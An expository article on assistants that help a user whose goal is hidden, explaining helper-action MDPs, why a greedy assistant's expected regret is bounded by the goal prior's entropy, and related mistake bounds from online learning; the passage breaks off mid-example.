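# How much a greedy assistant loses by not knowing your goal: regret against an omniscient helper

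## The setting: an assistant, a hidden goal and a helper who knows it

Decision-theoretic assistance is the study of how a helper should act when it can watch someone pursue a goal but cannot see what the goal is. For example, when a user opens or saves a file, the computer can't detect which folder they have in mind, but it can offer shortcuts to a few likely ones. A shortcut saves clicks only if it brings the user closer to the folder they want. A computer given the destination in advance would save as many clicks as possible, and the real assistant's regret is how far it falls short of that. The main result in this area is that, under certain conditions, a very simple assistant has small regret.

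Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich (2006), in *Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration*, described a working version for Windows called FolderPredictor. For each of the user's tasks, it tallies the folders where the user opens and saves files, giving recent visits more weight. The file dialog then opens at the top prediction, and icons at the side lead to the top three. Bao and colleagues counted the clicks needed to reach the right folder, where each click moves up to a parent folder or down into a subfolder, and assumed that the user always knows the shortest path. FolderPredictor makes its prediction only once. An assistant that also watched where the user clicked next could revise its suggestions, because every click gives some information about the destination.

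The general theory came from the same university, Oregon State. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007) treated the goal as the one hidden part of an otherwise visible planning problem, and argued that short-sighted rules for choosing help would be good enough in many domains. They ran user tests but gave no guarantees. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) defined the two models that the rest of the theory uses and proved limits on regret, which helped explain why such crude rules had done well. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) combined both strands in a journal article that reuses the 2007 title and adds an experiment on file-dialog data. The 2010 paper compares the assistant with an "omniscient assistant", which the 2014 article calls an "oracle".

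### A planning problem with one thing hidden

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of acting step by step in an uncertain world. It consists of states (the possible situations), actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a good policy collects a large total reward.

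A hidden-goal MDP adds a second actor and a goal. The person or program receiving help is the agent, and the helper is the assistant. Fern and Tadepalli build the model from these parts:

- S, the states, and G, a finite set of goals that the agent might have
- A, the agent's actions, and A′, the assistant's actions
- T(s, g, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ when the goal is g
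- R, the reward for each action, which may depend on the state and the goal
- π, the agent's policy, which gives the probabilities of the agent's actions in each state for each goal
- two probability distributions, one over starting states and one over goals

The distribution over goals is the goal prior, and I(g) stands for the probability of goal g before the episode starts.

Each episode starts with a randomly drawn state and goal. The agent and the assistant then alternate single actions until they run out of steps or the agent reaches the goal. (In a 2006 workshop version of the model, Fern and colleagues let the assistant take several actions in a row and end its turn by doing nothing.) The goal stays the same throughout the episode. The assistant sees the state and everything the agent does, but never the goal g. The analysis assumes that the assistant knows the rest of the model,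 including how the agent behaves under each goal, although a newly installed assistant would have to learn much of that. The two have no conflict of interest, because all rewards are defined from the agent's point of view.

The agent's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, but the assistant's must depend on the whole history, which contains the evidence about the goal. One of the 2007 test domains, the "doorman", illustrates this. An agent walks around a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood, food or gold, and must open a door before each move. The assistant can help by opening a door first. You can't tell from the agent's current square alone what it is after, but if it has just walked three squares east, its target is probably not in the west.

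One can also picture the hidden-goal MDP as a set of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, all with the same states. In each episode, the assistant acts in one of them but doesn't know which. If it knew the goal, it would face an ordinary planning problem. The model is a special case of the partially observable MDP, in which parts of the state may be hidden and may keep changing. Here only the goal is hidden, it never changes, and the agent's actions give evidence about it at every turn.

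Helping an agent whose goal is hidden is hard in general, because the definition doesn't require the agent's policy π to be sensible. An agent could behave identically under every goal until its last move, and the assistant would then learn the goal too late to help. Fern and Tadepalli had no performance guarantees for hidden-goal MDPs in general, so they narrowed the model.

### Help that the agent can take or leave

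The narrower model, the helper-action MDP, makes three assumptions, each of which rules out a way for assistance to go wrong. First, the agent is competent without help, at least approximately, so its actions are evidence of its goal. Second, it accepts any offer that suits its goal, so it never wastes useful help. Third, an unsuitable offer leaves it no worse off than no offer.

Formally, every agent action aᵢ has a matching helper action hᵢ. In the doorman grid, aᵢ might be walking east, and hᵢ opening the east door. For each state s and goal g there is a set Π(s, g) of actions that the agent considers acceptable, meaning roughly equally good ways to go on. A round of the episode then runs as follows:

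1. In state s, the assistant chooses a helper action hᵢ.
2. If aᵢ belongs to Π(s, g), the agent takes aᵢ and receives a bonus of 1.
3. If aᵢ does not belong to Π(s, g), the agent ignores the offer, draws an action from Π(s, g) according to a fixed distribution P(s, g), and receives nothing.
4. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on what the agent did and not on what the assistant offered.

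The bonuses are the only rewards in the model. Reaching the gold earns no points because a competent agent will get there anyway, and the set Π(s, g) already reflects what is good for the goal. The assistant only has to make the journey easier. Fern and colleagues set every bonus to 1 for simplicity. With unequal bonuses, most of their results still hold, but the main limit on regret grows by a factor equal to the largest bonus.

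Π(s, g) can contain several actions. Suppose the gold lies two squares north and three squares east. Going north and going east both start a shortest path, so both are acceptable. If the assistant opens the north or east door, the agent walks through it, so the assistant's choice affects the route the agent takes to the gold. If the assistant opens the south door, the agent ignores it and picks north or east, perhaps at random.

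The assistant learns more from a rejection than from an acceptance. When the agent accepts east, the assistant learns only that east was acceptable, not that the agent preferred it or would have gone east unprompted. When the agent rejects south and goes north, the assistant learns that south was unacceptable and north was acceptable. It can then rule out every goal for which south would have been acceptable or north would have been a mistake. The goals that remain are the consistent goals.

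The requirement that the agent accept every suitable offer is strict, because real people miss things on their screens. The model can accommodate fixed habits, since Π(s, g) contains just one action for a user who insists on one particular route. Problems arise when the assistant is wrong about Π, for instance because it counts every shortest path as acceptable to someone who will only take one of them.

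The assumption that help is harmless fits the doorman well. Opening the wrong door leaves the agent no worse off than opening none, so the assistant never has a reason to do nothing, and the helper-action MDP doesn't include that option. The assumption fits file shortcuts less well. Fern and colleagues write that a wrong shortcut adds no "(physical)" cost, and the qualifier matters because reading a useless suggestion takes attention. FolderPredictor also changes where the dialog opens. If it opens deep in the wrong branch, the user has to go up the tree and down again, and a shallower starting folder might have saved some of those clicks.

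Fern and Tadepalli argue that the model nonetheless suits many systems in which the user has the final say over what the assistant proposes. Auto-complete is a good example. They also list Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip", the animated help character in Office, which seems a weaker example because it is known largely for how much people minded having to ignore it. Later models penalize bad help.

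### Regret as a count of rejected offers

The regret of an episode is the reward the omniscient assistant would have earned minus the reward the actual assistant earned. In a helper-action MDP, calculating this difference only requires counting.

Suppose the episode has m rounds. The omniscient assistant knows g, so in every round it can offer an action from Π(s, g). This set is never empty, because the agent must be able to draw its own action from it. The agent accepts, and the assistant gets 1 point. Over the episode it gets m points however chance events turn out, so it doesn't need to foresee them.

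The actual assistant collects 1 for each offer that the agent accepts and 0 for each offer that the agent rejects. If the agent rejects k offers, then

regret = m − (m − k) = k.

A rejected offer is called a misprediction, because offering hᵢ amounts to predicting that the agent will accept aᵢ as its next action. An assistant with 4 rejected offers in 20 rounds has a regret of 4.

The omniscient assistant earns m along every route, so we can compare it with the actual assistant without matching their journeys step by step, even though different offers can send the agent along different routes and the two assistants may end up in different parts of the grid.

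The omniscient helper is a harsh benchmark. An assistant that starts out not knowing the goal can't be sure of matching it, so positive regret may come from that ignorance rather than from bad choices. Regret is also hard to interpret without the length of the episode, because three mispredictions hardly matter in a hundred rounds, but in four rounds they mean that the agent did most of the work alone.

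Fern and colleagues connect this problem to a machine learning framework that Littlestone published in 1988. In that framework, a learner predicts a yes-or-no label for each example in a sequence, learns the true label after each mistake, and tries to make few mistakes. The assistant's mispredictions correspond to those mistakes. But the assistant can choose among more than two predictions, and a Markov process generates the states, whereas Littlestone allowed an arbitrary sequence of examples. Several predictions can also be right at once, and the assistant's offer can determine which of them the agent acts on.

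Regret varies from episode to episode, so a policy can be summarized by its expected regret or its worst-case regret. Expected regret is the average over goals, weighted by their prior probabilities, and over the randomness of the agent and the world. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all goals and all ways the episode could unfold. For a fixed policy, an unlikely goal counts as much as a likely one in the worst case.

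The two can differ even in a small example. A home folder contains Current and Archive, Archive contains 2025 and Older, and Older contains 2024 and 2023. At each level the assistant highlights one of the two subfolders, and the user can open the highlighted one with a single keystroke. The user wants Current with probability 1/2, 2025 with probability 1/4, and 2024 and 2023 with probability 1/8 each. A "shallow" assistant highlights Current, then 2025, then 2024. A "deep" assistant highlights Archive, then Older, then 2023. The table gives the number of mispredictions before the user reaches the folder they want.

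| Destination | Prior probability | Shallow assistant | Deep assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1/8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1/8 | 3 | 0 |
| Expected regret | | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Worst-case regret | | 3 | 1 |

Both assistants average 7/8 of a misprediction per episode. At every level, the two subfolders are equally likely given what the user has done so far, so neither assistant ever offers the less likely one. The average therefore gives no reason to prefer either assistant, but a user who has to spend the week in the 2023 folder would much rather have the deep assistant.

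### Entropy: how much the assistant does not know

An assistant that is nearly sure of the goal should make few mispredictions, and one that faces many equally likely goals may make more. Entropy puts a number on that uncertainty. For a goal prior I, the entropy in bits is

H(I) = Σ I(g) · log₂(1/I(g)),

where the sum runs over all goals with a positive probability. The quantity log₂(1/I(g)) is the number of times one has to halve 1 to get down to I(g). A goal with probability 1/2 takes one halving and a goal with probability 1/8 takes three. Entropy is the average of these numbers, with each goal weighted by its probability.

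With eight equally likely folders, each has probability 1/8 and contributes (1/8) · 3 bits, so H = 8 · (1/8) · 3 = 3 bits.

For the four destinations in the table, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8,

H = (1/2) · 1 + (1/4) · 2 + (1/8) · 3 + (1/8) · 3 = 1.75 bits.

Four equally likely folders would give 2 bits, so knowing that the user favours Current reduces the assistant's uncertainty by a quarter of a bit. Entropy is zero when one goal has all the probability. It is largest when the prior is flat, where it equals log₂ of the number of goals, |G|. Doubling the number of equally likely folders therefore adds only one bit.

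Bits can also be understood as yes-or-no questions. Someone trying to find the destination in the table could ask "Is it Current?", then "Is it 2025?", then "Is it 2024?", stopping once the answer was settled. This takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75. The assistant in a helper-action MDP asks no questions and learns only from the agent's responses. Fern and Tadepalli proved that a greedy assistant's expected regret is still at most H(I). They found this satisfying because an agent that told the assistant its goal in the most efficient code would have to convey the same amount of information.

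## The greedy rule and why entropy limits its regret

An assistant that doesn't know the goal has two reasons to make an offer. The agent may accept it and collect the bonus, and the agent's response gives evidence about the goal that can improve later offers. Fern and Tadepalli studied an assistant that considers only the first reason, so it offers the help the agent seems most likely to accept now. They call this policy "myopic", and "greedy" means the same here.

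The assistant keeps a list of consistent goals, which at the start of the episode contains every goal with a positive prior probability. In each round it goes through four steps:

1. For each action the agent could take, it finds the goals on the list for which that action is acceptable and adds up their prior probabilities.
2. It offers the helper action with the largest total. If several actions tie, it may pick any of them.
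3. It observes what the agent does and which state the world moves to.
4. It strikes off every goal under which this could not have happened.

Let C be the list, G(s, a) the set of goals for which action a is acceptable in state s, and I(X) the total prior probability, or mass, of a set of goals X. The assistant offers the action a that maximizes I(C ∩ G(s, a)).

The greedy rule doesn't require planning ahead. In each round the assistant goes through the goals once for every action, which takes little computation as long as it can tell which actions suit which goals.

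The assistant never revises the prior probabilities of the goals that stay on the list. If we divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, we get what Fern and Tadepalli call a "coarsened" posterior. It depends only on whether the agent's behaviour was possible under each goal, while a full Bayesian posterior would also take into account how likely the behaviour was under each remaining goal.

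### One episode in the doorman grid

Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the doorman grid and is after one of four things:

- wood, two squares west and one north, with probability 1/2
- food, one square east and two north, with probability 1/4
- gold, three squares due east, with probability 1/8
- stone, two squares east and two south, with probability 1/8

Every step along a shortest path is acceptable. In this episode, the agent wants the gold. The table shows the mass behind each door, the door the greedy assistant opens, and the agent's move.

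| Round | Consistent goals | North | East | South | West | Door opened | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wood, food, gold, stone | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | north | east |
| 2 | gold, stone | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | east | east |
| 3 | gold, stone | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | south | east |

In round 1 the totals add up to more than 1, because a goal counts towards every action that suits it. North has the most support, so the assistant opens the north door, but the agent walks east. The assistant rules out wood and food, since an agent looking for either would have gone north. In round 2 the east door suits both remaining goals, so the agent uses it and the assistant learns nothing. In round 3 gold requires east and stone requires south, so the two actions are tied. The assistant picks south, but the agent goes east and reaches the gold. The assistant has mispredicted two of the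 three rounds.

A Bayesian assistant would have avoided the mistake in round 3. If the agent chooses at random among acceptable moves, an agent looking for stone would have gone east in round 1 only half the time, while one looking for gold would always have gone east. The exact posterior therefore makes gold twice as likely as stone, whereas the coarsened posterior still gives them equal probability.

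Accepted offers don't make the two posteriors differ, because the agent was certain to accept under every goal that stays on the list. The posteriors can differ only when the agent rejects an offer or when the world behaves differently under different goals. The proof below relies on ignoring the extra evidence, although doing so was wasteful in this episode.

### Why a rejected offer halves the remaining mass

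Fern and Tadepalli's main theorem is the entropy limit on the greedy assistant's expected regret. The proof starts with a single misprediction. Say the goals on the list have mass M, and the assistant offers action a but the agent takes action b. Let A be the goals on the list for which a was acceptable, and B the goals that remain after the rejection.

No goal can be in both A and B, because an agent with a goal in A would have accepted the offer. Both sets come from the old list, so

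I(A) + I(B) ≤ M.

B also can't have more mass than A. Action b is acceptable for every goal in B, so if B had been heavier, b would have had a larger total than a and the assistant would have offered b. Hence

I(B) ≤ I(A).

Together these give 2 · I(B) ≤ M, so at most half of the mass remains.

Fern and Tadepalli prove this step in two cases. If the offered action had at least half of the mass behind it, the rejection removes that mass. If it had less than half, so did every other action, including the one the agent took, and the remaining goals must all favour the agent's action.

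The case where no action has half the mass is less obvious. It can't arise in the episode above, because with those priors the most likely goal left always holds at least half of the remaining mass. It does arise with four equally likely goals due north, east, south and west, where every door has a mass of 1/4. If the assistant opens the north door and the agent walks south, only the southern goal is left, so one rejection has cut the mass from 1 to 1/4. If the assistant had learned only that the agent didn't want to go north, a mass of 3/4 would have remained. The proof therefore works only if the assistant sees what the agent does instead.

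### From halving to a cap for each goal

At the start of the episode the list has a mass of 1. Each misprediction at least halves it, and nothing that happens in between can increase it, because goals never return to the list. After n mispredictions the mass is at most 1/2ⁿ. The agent's true goal g is still on the list, since the agent never does anything that its own goal rules out. The list must therefore have a mass of at least I(g), which gives

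I(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ, or equivalently n ≤ log₂(1/I(g)).

This caps the number of mispredictions when the goal is g. For the four goals in the grid, the caps are 1 for wood, 2 for food, and 3 each for gold and stone. The agent's trip to the gold involved two mispredictions, one below the cap. The rejection in round 1 removed three quarters of the probability mass, so only one more misprediction was possible.

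To get the theorem, we average the caps over the goals, weighting each by its probability:

expected regret ≤ Σ I(g) · log₂(1/I(g)) = H(I).

In the grid this is 1.75. Mispredictions come in whole numbers, so the true limit can be a little lower than the formula's value. For example, with three equally likely goals, log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the assistant can make at most one misprediction.

This also explains the choice of the coarsened posterior. Because the assistant doesn't change the prior probabilities, the true goal keeps its full prior mass for the whole episode, and the list's total mass can't fall below that. Under the exact posterior, the probability of the true goal can fall whenever the agent picks an acceptable but unlikely action. The list's mass then has no fixed lower bound, and the counting argument no longer works.

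The shallow and deep folder assistants from earlier are both greedy and differ only in how they break ties. The caps on regret for Current, 2025, 2024 and 2023 are again 1, 2, 3 and 3. The shallow assistant reaches the cap for 2023, and the deep assistant reaches the cap for Current. Each has an average regret of 7/8, which is half the entropy, so the theorem's bound can be well above the actual regret.

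### What the cap depends on

The cap on mispredictions is a stronger result than the theorem about averages because it holds for every goal in every episode. It depends only on the goal's prior probability. If a user has 1,024 equally likely folders, the greedy assistant will make at most ten mispredictions, whether the episode lasts twenty rounds or two thousand. The limit is also the same whether the user can choose between two actions at each step or two hundred.

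Randomness doesn't affect the halving argument either, because the argument applies in any state, however the agent got there. Wind might carry the agent to a square it didn't choose, or the agent might choose at random between two good routes, but these events just change which states the assistant has to deal with. We use probability only at the end, when we average over goals.

The proof depends heavily on the agent's behaviour. If the agent overlooks a suitable offer even once, the assistant permanently rules out the true goal and the cap no longer holds. A single careless step in the wrong direction can have the same effect. The cap also depends on the assistant's prior. If the assistant wrongly gives the true goal a one-in-a-thousand chance, the agent may have to reject up to nine offers.

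When the bonuses are unequal, Fern and colleagues multiply the limit by the largest one, so a largest bonus of 5 and an entropy of 1.75 bits would limit expected regret to 8.75. This limit clearly holds when each goal leaves the agent only one acceptable action in each state, because the assistant's offers then can't change the agent's route and each rejection loses at most the largest bonus.

The extension is less secure when several actions are acceptable. Suppose the agent would accept either the north door, worth 1, or the east door, worth 5, and north has more probability mass. The greedy assistant opens the north door, while the omniscient assistant would have opened the east door and earned 4 points more. The greedy assistant has made no misprediction, so the remaining probability mass has not halved. It may therefore lose another 4 points in the next round. The limit holds only if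 the total reward is the same whichever acceptable action the assistant offers.

### The halving algorithm

The argument is older than the theory of assistance. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, used the mistake-counting framework mentioned earlier to study a learner with a finite list of functions, each of which answers yes or no for every possible example. One function is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. Littlestone measured success by the most mistakes the learner could ever make.

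One simple method is the halving algorithm. The learner keeps all the functions that agree with every answer so far and predicts the answer that most of them give for the new example. If the prediction is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining functions. It never discards the correct function, so if it starts with N functions, it makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With a thousand functions, it makes at most nine. Littlestone credited the idea to earlier work by Barzdin and Freivald, Mitchell, and Angluin.

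The greedy assistant takes a similar vote, with goals in place of functions and states in place of examples. Each goal's vote is weighted by its prior probability. A goal can vote for several actions, but the halving still works because a rejection removes every goal that voted for the offered action, even if it also voted for others.

With only two possible answers, the winner always has at least half of the votes. With more answers, it may have far less, as in the four-door example. Researchers in Latvia had already dealt with this case. Podnieks (1981), in *Прогнозирование следующего значения функции* ("Predicting the next value of a function"), described a strategy of Barzdin's for functions whose values can be any natural number. It predicts the value shared by the largest number of consistent functions, and it makes at most log₂ n errors when there are n functions. The greedy rule differs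 only in its weights and overlapping votes.

Those researchers also had limits that varied by hypothesis. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, cites a result by Barzdin and Freivald that some strategy can predict the nth function in a list with at most log₂ n errors. The strategy therefore makes few errors on a function near the top of the list, much as the assistant gets few rejections when the goal is a likely one. Podnieks proved that with strategies this good, the time needed for the kth prediction can grow as a double exponential in k. The greedy assistant avoids that problem because it has a finite list of goals and a known set of acceptable actions for each.

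Littlestone let an adversary choose the examples in the worst possible order, whereas the assistant's states come from a Markov process. But the proof of the cap doesn't use the probabilities of that process, so the cap would still hold if an adversary moved the agent around the grid, provided the agent kept behaving as the model requires.

Littlestone could not say how early the mistakes would happen, because an adversary who chooses the order of the examples could repeat an easy one many times before showing the learner anything difficult. The cap on the assistant's mispredictions has the same limitation. If all the likely goals lie at the far end of a long corridor, the agent will accept every offer along the corridor, and the mispredictions will come only where the paths divide. A long run of accepted offers is therefore no evidence that the assistant has worked out the goal.

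Littlestone also noted that the limit still holds if the learner updates its list only after mistakes. The same is true of the greedy assistant, because the halving argument uses only the goals it strikes off after rejections. The assistant could ignore what accepted offers reveal and still stay within every cap, although it might come closer to the caps.

### Rejections as bits of information

The folder example illustrates Fern and Tadepalli's comparison between the entropy limit and an efficient code for the goal. Suppose the user could identify the folder to the assistant by sending a code of zeros and ones. The code with the shortest average length gives likely folders short names, for instance 0 for Current, 10 for 2025, 110 for 2024 and 111 for 2023. These names have 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits, which are exactly the caps on mispredictions. So in this example, the greedy assistant never makes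 more mistakes than the number of digits the user would have to send.

The assistant has to get its information from what the user accepts and rejects, since the user doesn't send a code. Each rejection at least halves the mass on the list, so it is worth at least one bit. It can be worth more. In the four-door example, the agent rejected north and went south, which was worth two bits. Accepted offers can also carry information, and they add nothing to regret. At each level of the folder tree, the user's response is worth one bit, and half the time the user accepts, so both folder assistants average only half the entropy in mispredictions.

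The comparison with communication explains where the limit comes from, but it can overstate how much the assistant needs to know. Entropy measures the information needed to identify the goal completely, and good help often requires less. If a thousand equally likely files are all in the same folder, and the assistant only has to help the user get to that folder, the entropy is almost ten bits. But every offer that suits one file suits all the others, so the assistant makes no mispredictions, even though it never finds out which file the user wanted.

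When different goals do call for different help, some information has to get across. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) proves a version of this for a related problem, in which a robot chooses among options, known as arms, with unknown payoffs. The robot doesn't see the payoffs and has to rely on the actions of a person who does. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains, then implies that the person's actions must have conveyed at least

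(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits

about which arm is best. With 1,024 arms and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 8 bits. This result runs in the opposite direction to Fern and Tadepalli's. They showed that an assistant which gets its information from the agent's responses makes few mistakes, while the bandit result shows that an assistant which makes few mistakes must have received the information.

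The person's actions can be informative even when they are poor choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* considers someone who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss. This person keeps choosing inferior arms a fixed share of the time, but the robot can infer exactly what the last payoff was from each decision to stay or switch.

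## How close greedy help comes to the best possible

The entropy theorem puts an upper limit on the greedy assistant's average loss, but in the folder example the loss was only half that limit. The limit may be higher than it needs to be, or the greedy assistant may reach it on some harder problems. A cleverer assistant might also lose much less than the greedy one.

### A tree in which every assistant has to guess

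Fern and Tadepalli proved that on some problems no assistant can avoid logarithmic regret. One example is a folder tree in which every folder above the bottom level contains two subfolders and each bottom folder is equally likely to be the destination. With eight destinations, the user must choose left or right three times.

Half of the destinations that are still possible always lie to the left and half to the right. For the assistant, the user's next step is a coin flip, and the earlier steps give no clue to it. Any offer therefore fails at least half the time. The tree has log₂|G| levels, so every policy has an expected regret of at least

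(1/2) · log₂|G|.

For eight destinations this is 1.5 mispredictions. A flat prior over eight goals has an entropy of 3 bits, so the entropy theorem gives the greedy assistant a limit of 3 mispredictions, twice as many. That limit rules out nothing in this tree, because the episode lasts only three rounds and even an assistant whose every offer failed would satisfy it.

The greedy assistant averages exactly 1.5 mispredictions in the tree. It makes none for one destination, one for each of three others, two for each of another three, and three for the last. The worst destination therefore reaches the cap on mispredictions, while the average is half the cap.

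Both the lower bound and the entropy limit grow with the logarithm of the number of goals, so Fern and Tadepalli called their limit asymptotically tight. They described the remaining factor-of-two gap between the two as an open problem, as did Fern and colleagues in 2014.

The tree can be less regular. Suppose the user turns left or right with equal probability at every fork, but some branches end sooner than others. Every policy still fails at least half the time at each fork, so its expected regret is at least half the tree's average depth. The tree with Current, 2025, 2024 and 2023 is an example. Its average depth is 1.75, so no assistant could have averaged fewer than 7/8 mispredictions, which is what the shallow and deep assistants averaged. A destination at depth d in such a tree has probability 1/2ᵈ, so the average depth equals the entropy H, and every policy's expected regret is at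 least H/2.

In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023), Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues studied a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels, may randomize its predictions, and knows that one function on its list is always right. An adversary can build a tree of questions in which every path agrees with at least one function, and then answer by flipping coins. Filmus and colleagues proved that the lowest expected number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is exactly half the largest average depth of any such tree, so with two labels, no adversary can force more expected mistakes than the best coin-flipping one.

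### Where the factor of two had come up before

The same factor had appeared in statistics forty years before the theory of assistance. Consider someone who has to guess which of several classes an observation came from, and who always picks the likeliest one. Rényi had shown that the chance of a wrong guess is at most the average entropy that remains after the observation. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, showed that it is at most half of that. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, their inequality is

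min(p, 1 − p) ≤ (1/2) · h(p), where h(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The chance of error equals half the entropy when p is 0, 1/2 or 1. Between those points, the half-entropy curve lies above the straight lines that give the chance of error. At p = 0.9, the chance of error is 0.1 and half the entropy is about 0.23. Hellman and Raviv extended the result to any finite number of classes by merging two classes at a time.

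An assistant makes a series of guesses. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) analyzes the case where each guess is a yes-or-no label. The learner resembles Littlestone's, except that the unknown function comes from a known prior distribution. It predicts whichever label has the higher posterior probability. If that probability is p, the learner errs with probability 1 − p and gains h(p) bits on average from seeing the true label, so its chance of error is at most half the expected gain. The total expected gain over the series can't exceed H, the entropy of the prior, so the expected number of mistakes is at most H/2.

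Haussler and colleagues give a slightly tighter limit, which counts only the part of the entropy that the labels reveal. Differences between functions don't add to this limit if they never affect a label.

They also analysed a cruder learner, which draws one function at random from the posterior and copies its answer. On average, it makes at most twice as many mistakes as the learner that follows the more likely label, and its average is also at most H/2. An assistant that worked the same way would pick one plausible goal at random in each round and help with that.

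The half-entropy limit is loose when predictions are nearly always right. If p is 0.99, the learner's error rate is 0.01, but the limit, half the expected gain, is about 0.04. The limit is exact only when every prediction is either a coin flip or a certainty.

An assistant usually has more than two actions to choose from, and *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert* (Brânzei and Peres, 2018) allows any number. Its forecaster hears from n experts, at least one of whom is always right, and may randomize its predictions. When n is a power of two, the best forecaster makes exactly (1/2) · log₂ n mistakes on average in the worst case, while following the majority guarantees only an upper limit of log₂ n. The worst case already occurs with two options, so adding more doesn't increase this average.

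With two options, the best forecaster follows the majority with probability 1 + log₄ x, where x is the majority's share of the experts who have made no mistake. If those experts split three to one, the forecaster follows the majority about 79 per cent of the time. Occasionally voting for the minority stops an adversary from making the majority wrong every time.

If each goal leaves the agent only one acceptable action in each state, we can treat the goals as experts and the acceptable actions as their advice. An assistant that randomizes based on this advice has an expected regret of at most (1/2) · log₂|G| for every goal when |G| is a power of two. This bound removes the factor of two for a flat prior, but it doesn't cover agents with several acceptable actions, whose behaviour depends on what the assistant offers.

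### Half the entropy for an assistant that weighs the evidence

No published proof seems to cover those agents, but the reasoning of Haussler and colleagues extends to them. The derivation below adapts their argument to helper-action MDPs, and neither Fern and Tadepalli nor Fern and colleagues give it. It applies to a greedy assistant that uses the exact posterior, so in every round it offers the action that is actually most likely to be accepted.

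Let p be that probability, so the chance of a misprediction is 1 − p. We can measure the information in the agent's response by how far it moves the assistant's belief about the goal (the relative entropy). A response that only eliminates goals provides log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the combined probability the remaining goals had before the response. It provides more if it also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining goals.

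If the agent accepts, the goals that remain possible had a combined probability of p before the acceptance. Their relative odds don't change, because the agent would have accepted under all of them. The acceptance therefore gives exactly log₂(1/p) bits of information about the goal.

If the agent rejects the offer and takes another action, the remaining goals satisfy two conditions:

- They make the offered action unacceptable. Goals of this kind had a combined probability of 1 − p.
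- They make the agent's actual action acceptable. Goals of this kind had a combined probability of at most p, or the greedy assistant would have offered that action.

The remaining goals therefore had a combined probability of at most min(p, 1 − p), and the rejection is worth at least log₂(1/min(p, 1 − p)) bits. Averaging over acceptance and rejection gives

expected information ≥ p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/min(p, 1 − p)).

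The right-hand side is always at least 2(1 − p), which is twice the chance of a misprediction.

Suppose first that p is at least 1/2. Then the minimum is 1 − p, so the right-hand side is h(p), and Hellman and Raviv's inequality for two classes gives h(p) ≥ 2(1 − p).

If p is below 1/2, the minimum is p, so either response is worth at least log₂(1/p) bits. At p = 1/2, both log₂(1/p) and 2(1 − p) equal 1. As p falls, 2(1 − p) rises at a constant rate of 2, while log₂(1/p) rises at a rate of 1/(p · ln 2), which is above 2.88 in this range. So log₂(1/p) is larger than 2(1 − p) for every p below 1/2.

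| Chance of acceptance, p | Expected information, at least | Twice the chance of a misprediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 bits | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 1.8 |

In every round, then, the chance of a misprediction is at most half the information that the assistant can expect from the response. We now add this up over the episode. The expected total can't exceed H(I) bits, because that is enough to identify the goal completely. The way the world moves may also reveal something about the goal, but this information comes out of the same total without causing any mispredictions. Hence

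expected regret ≤ H(I)/2.

The folder trees show that no smaller multiple of the entropy would do, because every policy loses H/2 in them.

The halving proof gives a limit twice as high because it leaves out what the assistant learns from accepted offers.

### What the coarsened posterior loses and what it protects

Fern and Tadepalli's assistant uses the coarsened posterior, so it may misjudge the chance of acceptance. In the following example, this error raises its expected regret above H/2.

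Goal A has a prior probability of 0.51 and only one acceptable action in the first round. Goals B₁, B₂ and B₃ share the remaining 0.49 equally. Each of them makes the same three other actions acceptable, but an agent left to itself takes one of the three 99 per cent of the time: the first if its goal is B₁, the second if it is B₂ and the third if it is B₃.

In the first round, the greedy assistant offers A's action whichever posterior it uses, and the agent rejects it with probability 0.49. If the agent then takes the first of the other actions, the exact posterior gives B₁ a probability of 99 per cent. The coarsened posterior still gives the three B goals equal probability, because the action was possible under all of them.

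In the second round, the goal that the agent's action indicated requires one action, and the other two B goals require a different one. The coarsened rule chooses the action that suits the other two, which is wrong 99 per cent of the time. Its expected regret is 0.49 + 0.49 · 0.99, or about 0.98. The prior's entropy is about 1.78 bits, so H/2 is only 0.89. An assistant with the exact posterior would have an expected regret of just under 0.5.

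The difference can be larger when what happens in the world also gives evidence about the goal. Fern and colleagues let the world's transitions depend on the goal, partly so that the model can represent simple messages from the agent. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals. In the first round, which adds no regret, a screen shows the name of the true goal with probability 0.99 and otherwise shows one of the other seven at random. Three more rounds follow, and in each, half of the remaining goals require one action and half require another.

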